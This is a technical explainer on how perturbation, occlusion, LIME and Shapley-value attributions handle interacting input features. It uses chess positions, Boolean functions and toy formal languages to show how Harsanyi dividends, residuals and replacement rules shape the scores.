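# Perturbation and Occlusion Explanations When Input Features Interact Strongly

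## How removing inputs explains an output, and what interaction means

Removal-based explanations, which include perturbation and occlusion methods, account for a model's output by removing parts of the input or replacing them with something neutral, recording how the output changes, and giving each part a score. People apply them to photographs by covering patches, to sentences by deleting words, and to board games by taking pieces off the board. The scores are easy to interpret when each part affects the output independently. They are much harder to interpret when the effect of one part depends on which others are present, as it usually does in chess.

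*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a position in which the chess engine Stockfish, playing White, captures on h7 with its queen, which the black king is forced to take. White's rook then gives checkmate on h5, but only because a white bishop covers g6, the king's one escape square. Without the bishop, the king could escape to g6, leaving White a queen down. White's best move would then almost certainly be different, even though the bishop never moves in the winning line. But the rook and the queen are just as necessary, so there is no obvious way to say how much the bishop contributed.

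### Three choices behind every method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 published methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found that three choices define each one: how it removes inputs, which output it measures, and how it summarises the changes.

Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so removal methods need a replacement rule that specifies what to put in place of the removed part, such as a zero, a grey patch or a value sampled from other data. A few methods instead train a separate model for each set of inputs. In chess, the obvious replacement for a piece is an empty square, though some of the resulting positions are illegal.

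The measured output can be a predicted probability, an error on one example, or an error over a whole dataset, and this choice affects which inputs appear important. In another position from Puri and colleagues, White plays a bishop to b6, where it attacks a rook and the black queen, and a white knight on a4 protects it. Removing White's queen, which has no part in this, changes the value of the position a great deal, but it changes the value of every available move by about the same amount. The white queen therefore looks vital if one measures the value of the position and nearly irrelevant if one measures the preference for the bishop move over the alternatives. Removing the knight lowers the value of the bishop move far more than that of the other moves.

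The summary turns these measurements into something a person can read, usually one number per input. Any replacement rule can be combined with any output and any summary, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing them. A misleading score can therefore come from the replacement rule, the choice of output or the summary, and changing the summary will not repair a bad replacement rule.

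The first two choices together give a value function, v(S), which is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are kept and the rest are removed by the stated rule. If N is the set of all n inputs, v(N) is the ordinary output and v(∅) is the output with everything removed. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, defines v(S) as the engine's estimate of White's winning chances when the board holds only the two kings and the pieces in S. The kings stay because no position is valid without them, and v(∅) is 0.5 because bare kings are a draw. Spinnato points out that chess players already do something similar when they ask themselves what a position would look like without a certain piece.

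There are 2ⁿ possible sets S. The starting position in chess has 30 pieces besides the kings, so there are over a billion boards to evaluate. A table of that size is too long to read, and computing one for larger inputs is infeasible.

### Three ways to turn v into scores

The occlusion score is the simplest summary. Run the model on the complete input, remove input i alone, run it again, and subtract:

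occlusion score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The name comes from work on image classifiers by Zeiler and Fergus in 2014, who covered part of a picture with a grey square. The method needs one extra run per input, so it takes little compute. It uses only boards with a single piece missing, so the score leaves out any effect of removing two pieces together.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, uses many removals at once. It draws random sets of inputs to keep and records v(S) for each set S. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output as a constant plus a fixed amount bᵢ for each input present. The fit gives some sets more weight than others, normally those closest to the complete input, and often includes a penalty that pushes small amounts to zero. The fitted bᵢ are the scores. If v is not close to linear, LIME still returns a score for every input, and readers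 can't tell from the scores alone how poor the fit was.

The Shapley value is older than either. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. Put the inputs in some order and start with none of them present. Add them one at a time, and note how much v changes at the moment input i arrives. Then average that change over all possible orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same set S comes before i gives the usual formula:

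φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) because the changes in each order add up to that amount. SHAP, the software that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, made this summary the most common one. With many inputs, SHAP uses only a sample of the sets. Spinnato allows at most 10,000 altered boards per position.

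A piece's Shapley value is easy to mistake for its occlusion score, which measures how much the evaluation would change if that piece came off the current board. Spinnato warns that the Shapley value does not measure this change. It averages the piece's effect over boards with any number of the other pieces present, many of which could never arise from the game in progress. The occlusion score is therefore the one to use for the effect of losing a bishop now. Shapley values are suited to splitting the whole evaluation among the pieces because they add up, which occlusion scores generally do not.

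### Interaction between two inputs

Two inputs interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Writing v(12) for the output with both kept and v(1) for the output with only the first, the interaction is

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

Suppose the output is 1 if a mating attack works and 0 if it fails. If the attack needs both a rook and a bishop, then v(12) = 1 and the other three terms are 0, so the interaction is +1. Suppose instead that two pieces both guard the king's escape square and either one is enough. Then v(12), v(1) and v(2) are all 1 and v(∅) is 0, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If each input adds its own amount, say 2 and 3, the interaction is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0.

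Some accounts leave out the last term, v(∅). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the interaction as the difference between v(12) and v(1) + v(2), which is correct when v(∅) is zero. Spinnato's value function gives a board with only the two kings a score of 0.5, so dropping the term would produce an interaction of −0.5 between any two pieces whose effects are independent.

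*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes interaction geometrically. The four combinations of inputs (both present, only the first, only the second, neither) are the corners of a rectangle, and each corner is raised to the height of its output. The interaction is zero exactly when all four raised points lie on one plane, and its size is how far the fourth point lies above or below the plane through the other three.

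People usually call a positive interaction synergy and a negative one redundancy, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) does. These labels fit when the inputs push the output up but mislead when they push it down. Tsang and colleagues discuss a film review containing the words "bad" and "awful". If, for illustration, each word alone lowers a sentiment score by 1 and the two together lower it by 1.5, the interaction is −1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +0.5, which is positive even though the words are largely redundant. The sign shows whether the joint effect is above or below the sum of the separate effects, regardless of whether the joint effect raises or lowers the output.

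The choice of output can also create an interaction. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Spinnato converts a score s into a winning probability with the curve 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s)). Suppose two pieces each add exactly 300 centipawns to a level position, whatever else is on the board. Their interaction in centipawns is zero. But the winning probability is 0.50 with neither piece, 0.75 with either one alone, and 0.90 with both, which gives an interaction of about −0.10. This happens because the curve flattens as it nears certainty, so the second piece adds less probability than the first.

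When there are more than two inputs, the others may be present or absent while we test a pair. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define the same four-term difference with any set T of other inputs present. The difference can change with T, even in sign. For example, a rook and a bishop that together give checkmate on an open board may no longer do so when a black knight defends.

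### Interaction is not correlation

Interaction describes how a function combines its inputs, while correlation describes which inputs tend to occur together in the data, and either can exist without the other. For example, the XOR function of two fair coin tosses outputs 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. The tosses are independent, but they interact, because knowing one result doesn't help predict the output unless you also know the other. If a model instead adds two inputs that are copies of each other, the inputs are perfectly correlated but don't interact.

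*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) finds both interaction and dependence in house-price data. Longitude and latitude interact: each predicts little alone, but they add a lot in combination with the other inputs because together they fix the location. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone, but longitude and latitude can replace it because the inputs are dependent. The two effects can also mask each other. The paper constructs one dataset with neither interaction nor correlation and another with plenty of both. In each, either input alone explains exactly half the variation in the outcome and the pair explains all of it. The paper measures predictive power over a whole dataset rather than explaining a single output, but v(S) can mix the two effects in a similar way.

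The rule for replacing removed inputs can create an interaction that the model itself doesn't have. Suppose a model adds two inputs that are always equal, either both +1 or both −1 with equal chance, and we want to explain its output of 2 for (+1, +1). Let v(1) and v(2) be the outputs when only the first or only the second input is kept. If a removed input is replaced with 0, v(1) and v(2) are both 1 and the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, as it should be for addition. If a removed input is instead replaced with a value consistent with the kept one, that value must be +1, so v(1) and v(2) are both 2 and the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. Fumagalli and colleagues show that for a linear model with two normally distributed inputs, a fixed or independently drawn replacement gives no interaction, while a replacement conditioned on the kept input generally gives one whenever the inputs are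 correlated. Chess positions contain many such correlations (a king on g1 usually has pawns in front of it), so a claim that two pieces interact is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced them.

### Why games and symbolic tasks make good tests

Removing an input is easy to define in chess, where a piece is either on its square or not, whereas in a photograph it is unclear what the parts are or what removing one would mean. However, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, argue that adding or removing one chess piece is likely to change the nature of a position drastically, which makes it hard to isolate any piece's "contribution".

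The measured evidence for this is limited. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) took 25 chess puzzles and shifted one king or pawn, keeping each position legal. A language model changed its move in 96% of the variants. However, puzzles are sharper than ordinary positions, and a changed move does not prove that the position required a different one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested Leela, a strong neural network, on positions where adding one pawn or relocating one piece cut the probability of its original top move to below 10%. The researchers searched for such changes and discarded the rest, so their positions show that small changes can be decisive, but not how often they are.

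The other attraction is that the rules are known, though in chess this helps only partly. The rules determine whether a position is legal and whether it is mate, but not how good a quiet position is. In a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by an exact grammar, the rules determine whether each string is valid. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) train small networks to tell valid strings from minimally corrupted ones until the networks make no mistakes. In one of their languages, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. A network that is always right about these strings must be comparing the first two symbols, so an explanation that finds no interaction between them is very probably wrong.

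We can list every value of v for a Boolean function, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, so no uncertainty about those values remains. The examples are three-input versions of AND (output 1 if all three inputs are 1), OR (output 1 if at least one is) and parity (output 1 if an odd number are). In the case to explain, all three inputs are 1, and removing an input sets it to 0.

| Inputs kept | x₁ x₂ x₃ | AND | OR | Parity |
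|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The functions agree in the first and last rows, so each leaves the same total of 1 to explain, and they differ only in the rows between. AND behaves like the queen, rook and bishop in the mating attack, where two of the three achieve nothing. OR behaves like three pieces guarding one square, where any one is enough. With parity, adding an input switches the output on or off depending on how many are already present, so no input consistently raises or lowers the output.

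## How a joint effect is divided among single inputs

Two inputs can interact only as a pair, but three inputs can interact as three different pairs and as a triple. A list with one score per input has no separate place for these joint effects, so each one must either be included in the scores of the inputs involved or be left out. Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley value differ in the fraction of a joint effect that they add to each of those scores.

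### Harsanyi dividends

The economist John Harsanyi defined the necessary quantity in 1963. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S, written I(S), is the part of v(S) that the smaller subsets of S do not account for. It is easiest to compute from the bottom up. The dividend of the empty set is v(∅). The dividend of input 1 is what it adds to that, v(1) − v(∅). For a pair, take v(12) and subtract the three dividends already found. This leaves v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), the four-term interaction between two inputs. Carrying on to larger sets gives a general formula:

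I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For three inputs it reads v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅).

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to stones on a Go board. In the paper, v(S) is the network's log-odds of a White win when only the stones in S are left on the board. If three stones have a dividend of 0.4, for example, 0.4 of White's advantage depends on all three being there.

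Each dividend is whatever was left after subtracting the smaller ones, so adding them all back returns the output:

v(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of I(T)

The general formula gives the same result. If we substitute it for each I(T), the output v(R) of a smaller set R appears once for every T between R and S. Half of these terms have a plus sign and half have a minus sign, so they cancel. Only v(S), which appears once, remains.

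These are the dividends of the three-input cases:

| Group | AND | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| each single input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| each pair | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| sum over all seven groups | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AND has one nonzero dividend, which belongs to the triple, while OR has seven. In OR, the single inputs contribute 3 in total, the pairs subtract 3, and the triple adds 1. Dividends describe every function as a sum of ANDs, and writing OR that way takes seven terms, so the seven terms don't imply that a model computing OR has learned seven patterns. Zhou and colleagues add a separate type of term for OR relationships when they explain Go positions.

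For parity, a group of k inputs has a dividend of (−2)^(k−1), so with ten inputs the dividend largest in magnitude is −512, even though the output is always 0 or 1. Measurement errors can also accumulate, because computing a ten-input dividend requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. Zhou and colleagues allow for small noise terms in the network's output for this reason.

### How much of a dividend each member receives

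*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses functions that output a constant when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Each of these is a pure AND, and any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of them, with the dividends as the constants. If a method's scores for a sum of value functions are the sums of its scores for each one, then how it divides a pure AND determines its scores for any model. Occlusion, the Shapley value and an ordinary linear fit all have this additive property. LIME has it only when its fit has no penalty.

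Occluding input i removes the dividend of every group that contains i and leaves the other dividends unchanged, so the score of i is the sum of the dividends of all the groups it belongs to. Occlusion therefore counts each group's full dividend once for every member, so the scores can add up to far more than the output.

The opposite measurement adds input i alone to an empty input, which gives v(i) − v(∅). This score includes only the input's own dividend and no joint effects.

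The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all orders in which the inputs can be added. In any one order, a group's dividend enters the output when the group's last member is added, and that member receives all of it. Each member of a group of size s is last in 1/s of the orders, so each receives 1/s of the dividend. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the same division from axioms. In a pure AND, inputs outside the group have no effect and get nothing, the group's members are interchangeable and get equal amounts, and the amounts must add up to the total.

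Suppose the linear fit minimises the average squared error, without weights or a penalty, over random masks that keep each input independently with probability 1/2. The fitted amount bᵢ is then the average output over the masks that keep i minus the average over the masks that remove it. A group of size s that contains i is never complete when the mask removes i. If the mask keeps i, the group is complete with probability 1/2^(s−1), because the mask must also keep the other s − 1 members. Each member therefore receives 1/2^(s−1) of the group's dividend. This score is the Banzhaf value from game theory.

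If masks keep each input with probability p instead of 1/2, each member of a group of s inputs receives p^(s−1) of the group's dividend, by the same argument. An input's score approaches its occlusion score as p approaches 1, and the score for adding the input alone as p approaches 0. The average of p^(s−1) over all p between 0 and 1 is 1/s, which is each member's share under the Shapley value, as Guillermo Owen showed in 1972.

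The weights in LIME have the same effect as changing p. If each missing input multiplies a mask's weight by 1/3, the fit is the same as if masks kept each input with probability 3/4, and each member of a group of three receives 9/16 of the dividend instead of 1/4. Two people who run LIME on the same chess position with different weights can therefore get different scores for the same bishop, even if neither made an error.

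### What the scores confuse

Applied to the dividends of AND, OR and parity, these rules give every input the following score:

| Method | Share of a dividend of a group of size s | AND | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/s | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Linear fit, uniformly random masks | 1/2^(s−1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Adding the input alone | 1 if s = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

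In the parity function, for example, input 1 belongs to two pairs and the triple. Its occlusion score is 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1, its Shapley value is 1 − 1 − 1 + 4/3 = 1/3, and its share in the linear fit is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

Occlusion gives the same scores for AND and parity, because removing any one input turns the output off in both. Removing a second input would turn parity back on and leave AND off, but occlusion removes only one input at a time. It also gives 0 to every input of OR. For example, if three pieces guard a king's escape square, occlusion gives each piece a score of 0. That is right for each piece alone, since the other two would still guard the square, but badly wrong for the three together.

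The linear fit assigns the inputs the same coefficients for AND as for OR, and coefficients of zero for parity. The constant term distinguishes AND from OR, since it is −1/4 for AND and 1/2 for OR. The fit explains 3/7 of the variation in the output for both AND and OR, and none for parity. A chart that shows only one bar per input omits both the constant term and the share of variation explained.

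The Shapley value gives each of the three inputs a score of 1/3 in all three cases, so the scores don't distinguish the cases. Any method has this problem if it gives interchangeable inputs equal scores and makes the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is 1 in each case.

Occlusion gives the inputs of AND and parity the same score, and adding an input alone gives the inputs of OR and parity the same score, so it helps to read the two measures together. An input of AND has an occlusion score of 1 and adds 0 alone, because it is necessary for the output but has no effect without the others. An input of OR has an occlusion score of 0 and adds 1 alone, because it is enough by itself and the others can replace it. An input of parity scores 1 on both measures. An input that added 1 to the output whatever the others did would also score 1 on both, but three such inputs would give a total of 3, whereas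 the total for parity is 1.

Part of this success comes from the small size of the examples. For three inputs, the two scores together use all eight rows of the table of v. For n inputs, they use 2n + 2 of the 2ⁿ rows, which is 22 out of 1,024 when n is ten. The scores can fail with as few as four inputs. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of the four are present and 0 otherwise. Removing one input from the full set or adding one to the empty set leaves the output unchanged, so every input scores 0 both ways. The same happens if the threshold is three inputs instead of two.

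### Why no list of scores matches every removal

You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sum-of-Parts* that there is a limit to how well any list of single-input scores can do, whatever method produced it. This limit applies to scores based on any share, including 1, 1/s and 1/2^(s−1). They test a list by removing a set of inputs from the complete input and comparing the fall in the output with the sum of the removed inputs' scores. The absolute difference is the deletion error for that set. The insertion error is the same comparison for adding a set to an empty input. They sum each error over all possible sets.

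For a three-input AND, the deletion errors cannot all be zero. Removing any one input lowers the output by 1, so each score should be 1 and the three should add up to 3. Removing all three inputs also lowers the output by 1, so the scores should add up to 1. Whatever the scores are, the errors on these four removals total at least 3 − 1 = 2. Scores of 1/2 each keep the total error over all removals at this minimum, because they give no error when two inputs are removed. The total error is 3 for Shapley values, 4 for the uniform linear fit, and 5 for occlusion scores.

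The general proof has the same structure. Finding the best scores means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which is called a linear program. Every linear program has a companion problem, the dual, whose solutions give lower bounds on the original's minimum. You et al. solved these programs for 2 to 20 inputs, fitted an exponential curve to the minimum deletion error for AND, and conjectured that the exponential growth continues.

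A short calculation settles the conjecture for AND. The inputs are interchangeable, so at least one best list gives them all the same score. Minimising over that score gives a total of C(d, d/2) − 1 for d inputs, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of them (rounding down if d is odd). This total is 2 for three inputs, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty, where the fitted curve gives about 185,000.

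The summed deletion error grows because the number of sets in the sum doubles with every added input. For AND, the average error falls from 0.25 with three inputs to about 0.18 with twenty. But a low average can hide a large error for removing a single input, which is the removal people care about most. With twenty inputs, the best scores are between 1/11 and 1/10 each, although removing any one input lowers the output by 1.

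The insertion errors show the same weakness in the measure. You et al. prove that for AND of any number of inputs, an explanation that assigns zero to every input has a total insertion error of at most 1, since the output stays at 0 until the last input is inserted. An explanation in which no input matters therefore passes every insertion test but one. The pattern is reversed for OR, where the minimum total error with three inputs is 2 for insertion and 1 for deletion. Parity has a minimum of 4 for both.

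Insertion error is hard to keep low when ANDs overlap. You et al. consider the sum of two products that share a third of the inputs, as when one bishop supports two separate attacks, and again find numerically that the minimum error grows roughly exponentially. They call the inputs in these examples highly correlated, but their proofs concern products of inputs and assume no data distribution. The limit therefore comes from interaction and would remain if the inputs were statistically independent.

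One proposed remedy is to score groups of inputs, which brings both errors to zero if there is a group for every product in the function. For on/off inputs, these group scores are the dividends. Scores for single inputs are still useful for narrower purposes. Occlusion scores exactly match the effect of removing any one input, and Shapley values add up exactly to the effect of removing all of them. For three-input AND, no list of single-input scores can do both.

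### Measuring what the Shapley value leaves out

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) measure how much information the Shapley value discards. They treat the sets of inputs as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two sets that differ by one input. Each edge carries the change in v, the value of a set, when that input is added. With three inputs, input 1 has four edges, one for each combination of the other two, and its Shapley value is a weighted average of the four changes. The average loses no information if all four changes are equal.

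The Shapley residual measures what an input's Shapley value leaves out when the amount the input adds depends on which others are present. To compute it for input 1, the method fits a function on the corners of the cube. The function's changes should match, as closely as possible in squared error, those of input 1 along input 1's edges and zero along all other edges. By a theorem of Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst, the function's rise from the empty corner to the complete one is the Shapley value of input 1. The residual is the mismatch that remains on the edges. Kumar and colleagues show that it is zero on every edge if and only if the input adds the same amount whatever else is present. They define the residual of a set of inputs as the sum of its members' residuals, which is zero exactly when the set does not interact with anything outside it.

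Two of the paper's models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, show what residuals add to Shapley values. When all three inputs are 1 and a removed input takes random values that average 0, every Shapley value in both models is 1, even though increasing x₂ changes the second model's output twice as fast as increasing x₁ does. The residuals of the first model are all zero. In the second, x₁ has a zero residual, while x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero one. The pair of x₂ and x₃ has a zero residual, so those two inputs interact only with each other.

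They also trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the average prediction is 0.24 when neither input is known. Learning the light level raises the prediction to 0.40 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is known. Light therefore contributes +0.16 in the first case and −0.24 in the second, and its Shapley value is the average, −0.04. A reader would take light for a minor input, even though it lowers the prediction almost to zero when the hour is known. Occlusion gives light −0.24 here and leaves a large residual.

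A large residual indicates that the Shapley value hides an interaction, but its size does not identify the kind of interaction. Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual by the length of the input's own changes. This ratio is 0 when there is no interaction, about 0.65 for each input of AND or OR, and about 0.82 for parity. The full residual would separate AND from OR, but it has one entry for every edge of the cube, so when there are many inputs it is no easier to read than v itself.

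Computing exact residuals also requires every value of v, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 inputs. When the paper appeared, nobody had tested whether residuals help people make better decisions. Four runs of the model can be enough to detect an interaction, though. If an input's occlusion score differs from what it adds alone, its contribution depends on the other inputs, and its residual cannot be zero. This test works for AND and OR but misses parity, where both numbers are 1. Testing the input with just one of the others present reveals the interaction in parity, because the input then contributes −1.

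### A limit that does not depend on interaction

Shapley values can be unreliable for some purposes even when inputs do not interact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that these scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The counterexamples in the proof are sums of one-input functions, so they contain no interactions.

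Changing a one-input model only far from the value being explained can give it any SHAP score at that value, whether its output rises, falls or stays flat nearby. The SHAP score of a model's only input is the model's output minus its average output over some background data. In this example, the input x ranges from 0 to 10 and the background data is spread evenly over that range. A rising model that outputs x, a falling model that outputs 10 − x and a flat model that always outputs 5 all output 5 at x = 5 and average 5, so each gets a score of 0 there. Lowering all three outputs by 4 wherever x is below 2.5 or above 7.5 reduces each average by 2 and raises each score to 2, although the models are unchanged near x = 5.

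A rule based only on the score must give the same answer for all three models. If it labels the rising one "rising", it also labels the falling one "rising", so across such models its rate of correct detections equals its rate of false alarms, which is no better than a coin flip. The theorem covers every method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus its average, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not add up to that total. The models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way far from it, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

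This worst-case result shows that the scores carry no guarantee, but not how often they mislead on ordinary models. It also doesn't apply directly to removing pieces, because it assumes inputs that can change by small amounts, and a bishop is either on its square or off it. But something similar happens in the three-input cases, where every Shapley value is 1/3 even though removing one input changes the output for AND and parity but not for OR.

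Bilodeau and colleagues respond to their theorem by asking what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know whether a smooth model's output rises or falls immediately around the input, a nonzero slope there gives the answer, and SHAP is the wrong tool.

The Shapley value can also be used to tell whether an input ever matters, if adding inputs never lowers the output, as with AND and OR. Every contribution is then zero or positive, so their average is zero only when each of them is zero. If contributions can have either sign, they can cancel, and an input that matters can have a Shapley value of zero. Kumar and colleagues invent an admissions rule under which one department admits only men and the other admits only applicants who are not men. For a non-male applicant to the department that admits only men, the Shapley values of gender and department are both 0, although changing either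 one would change the decision. In a related dispute about logical relevance, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with sets of inputs that keep the prediction fixed.

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) showed that when inputs are so correlated that they are nearly linear copies of one another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that some equally good models rank the inputs in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to another. The paper proposes averaging the scores over an ensemble of models. The result matters to someone who wants to learn about the data and could have trained a different model just as well, but much less to someone explaining a particular chess engine, who has only one model to be faithful to.

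### What repeated queries add

Once the task is clearly defined, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task, and they prove guarantees for this approach. The number of runs depends on the question. Checking whether the evaluation falls when the bishop is removed takes one extra run, and checking whether any one of three defenders would be enough takes three. Another question is how often removing the bishop changes the engine's preferred move when the other pieces are present or absent at random. Running the engine on about 385 random boards, each with and without the bishop, is enough to estimate that frequency to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however many pieces there are.

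Queries can also find joint effects that single scores miss. When at least two of four inputs must be present, removing any one or two changes nothing, but removing any three turns the output off. With 30 pieces, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which is manageable for an engine that evaluates a board quickly, but there are 142,506 groups of five.

It is hard to know which combinations of inputs to test. In an AND of 30 inputs, a given input matters only when the other 29 are all present, which is one combination in about 537 million. Random queries would almost certainly miss it, but removing a single input from the complete set reveals the effect. In an OR of 30 inputs, a given input matters only when the other 29 are all absent, so the search has to start from the empty set. In chess, that means starting from a board with almost no pieces, which an engine trained on full games may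 evaluate poorly.

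## What stands in for a removed input

Every score for AND, OR and parity so far has depended on one replacement rule, which sets a removed input to 0. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides the value of each removed input, and that v(S) is the average output over the tosses. The functions and the formulas for the scores stay the same, but the results change:

| | AND, set to 0 | AND, coin | OR, set to 0 | OR, coin | Parity, set to 0 | Parity, coin |
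|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of each single input | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividend of each pair | 0 | 1/8 | −1 | −1/8 | −2 | 0 |
| Dividend of all three | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/3 | 7/24 | 1/3 | 1/24 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

AND had one nonzero dividend and now has seven equal ones. Parity had large dividends at every order and now has only one, because replacing any of its inputs with a coin toss makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. The order of an interaction therefore depends on both the replacement rule and the function. The Shapley values now differ between the three cases because the totals to divide, v(N) − v(∅), are 7/8, 1/8 and 1/2 instead of 1.

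The rule could also set removed inputs to 1. All three inputs are already 1, so removing them would change nothing and every score would be 0. A fixed replacement always gives a score of 0 to inputs that already have the replacement value. In chess, a rule that empties squares gives 0 to every empty square, even when an open file or a free escape square decides the game.

### Three rules on a two-string language

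Most methods replace removed inputs using one of three rules. A fixed baseline puts a constant in place of each removed input. Independent replacement, which many papers call marginal or interventional, draws the missing values from the data without regard to the remaining inputs. Conditional replacement draws them only from examples that agree with the remaining inputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats all three as one operation, in which v(S) is the average output when the kept inputs stay fixed and the others are drawn from a distribution that depends on the rule.

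Take a language with two valid strings, 00 and 11, which occur equally often. A model outputs the first symbol and makes no use of the second. These are the results for the string 11:

| | Baseline of 0 | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, nothing kept | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v, first symbol kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v, second symbol kept | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| v, both kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, first symbol | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
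| Shapley value, second symbol | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Occlusion score, first symbol | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Occlusion score, second symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules disagree most when only the second symbol remains. Conditional replacement must fill in a 1, since 01 is not in the language, so the output is always 1. The second symbol gets as much Shapley credit as the first, although the model never uses it. Occlusion makes the opposite error and scores both symbols 0, including the one the model uses, because the remaining symbol always determines the removed one.

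The credit shrinks as the link between the inputs weakens. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same model with two bits that match with probability p. For the input (1, 1), the unused bit has a conditional Shapley value of (p − 1/2)/2, which reaches zero only when the bits are independent. When p is 0.9, the unused bit gets 0.2 and the bit the model uses gets 0.3.

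Both of the other rules avoid this error by feeding the model invalid strings such as 01. This does no harm when the model is a simple formula, and it is necessary for explaining how a model detects invalid inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 for the valid strings and 0 for 01 and 10. Under conditional replacement, the model receives only valid strings, so v(S) is 1 for every S and no input gets any credit. Under independent replacement, v(S) is still 1 when nothing is kept, because the whole string then comes from the data, but it falls to 1/2 when only one symbol is kept. Each symbol therefore has an occlusion score of 1/2, and the interaction between them is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1 = 1.

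### The dispute over conditional replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it to argue that independent replacement is the right way to drop an input. If we observe that the second symbol is 1, we learn that the first is 1 too, but setting the second symbol to 1 doesn't change the first. SHAP's original theory uses conditional averages, while parts of the software compute independent ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is correct and the theory is mistaken, so they think attempts to "improve" SHAP by making it conditional are flawed. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, and rejects conditional averaging whenever inputs are correlated because it misrepresents correlations as causal effects.

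Independent replacement can, however, hide indirect discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders discriminate by neighbourhood. If a model uses postcode but not race, independent replacement gives race a score of 0, whereas conditional replacement can reveal that postcode is standing in for race. Independent replacement also tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional replacement in risk management because these impossible combinations can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large scores.

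Much of the disagreement is about what the user wants to know. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, independent replacement addresses how the output would change if someone forced an input to another value, while conditional replacement addresses how the expected output changes when someone learns the input's value. The two answers are the same only when the inputs are independent. The question of what a bishop does in an engine's calculation is about forcing a change, which favours Janzing's side.

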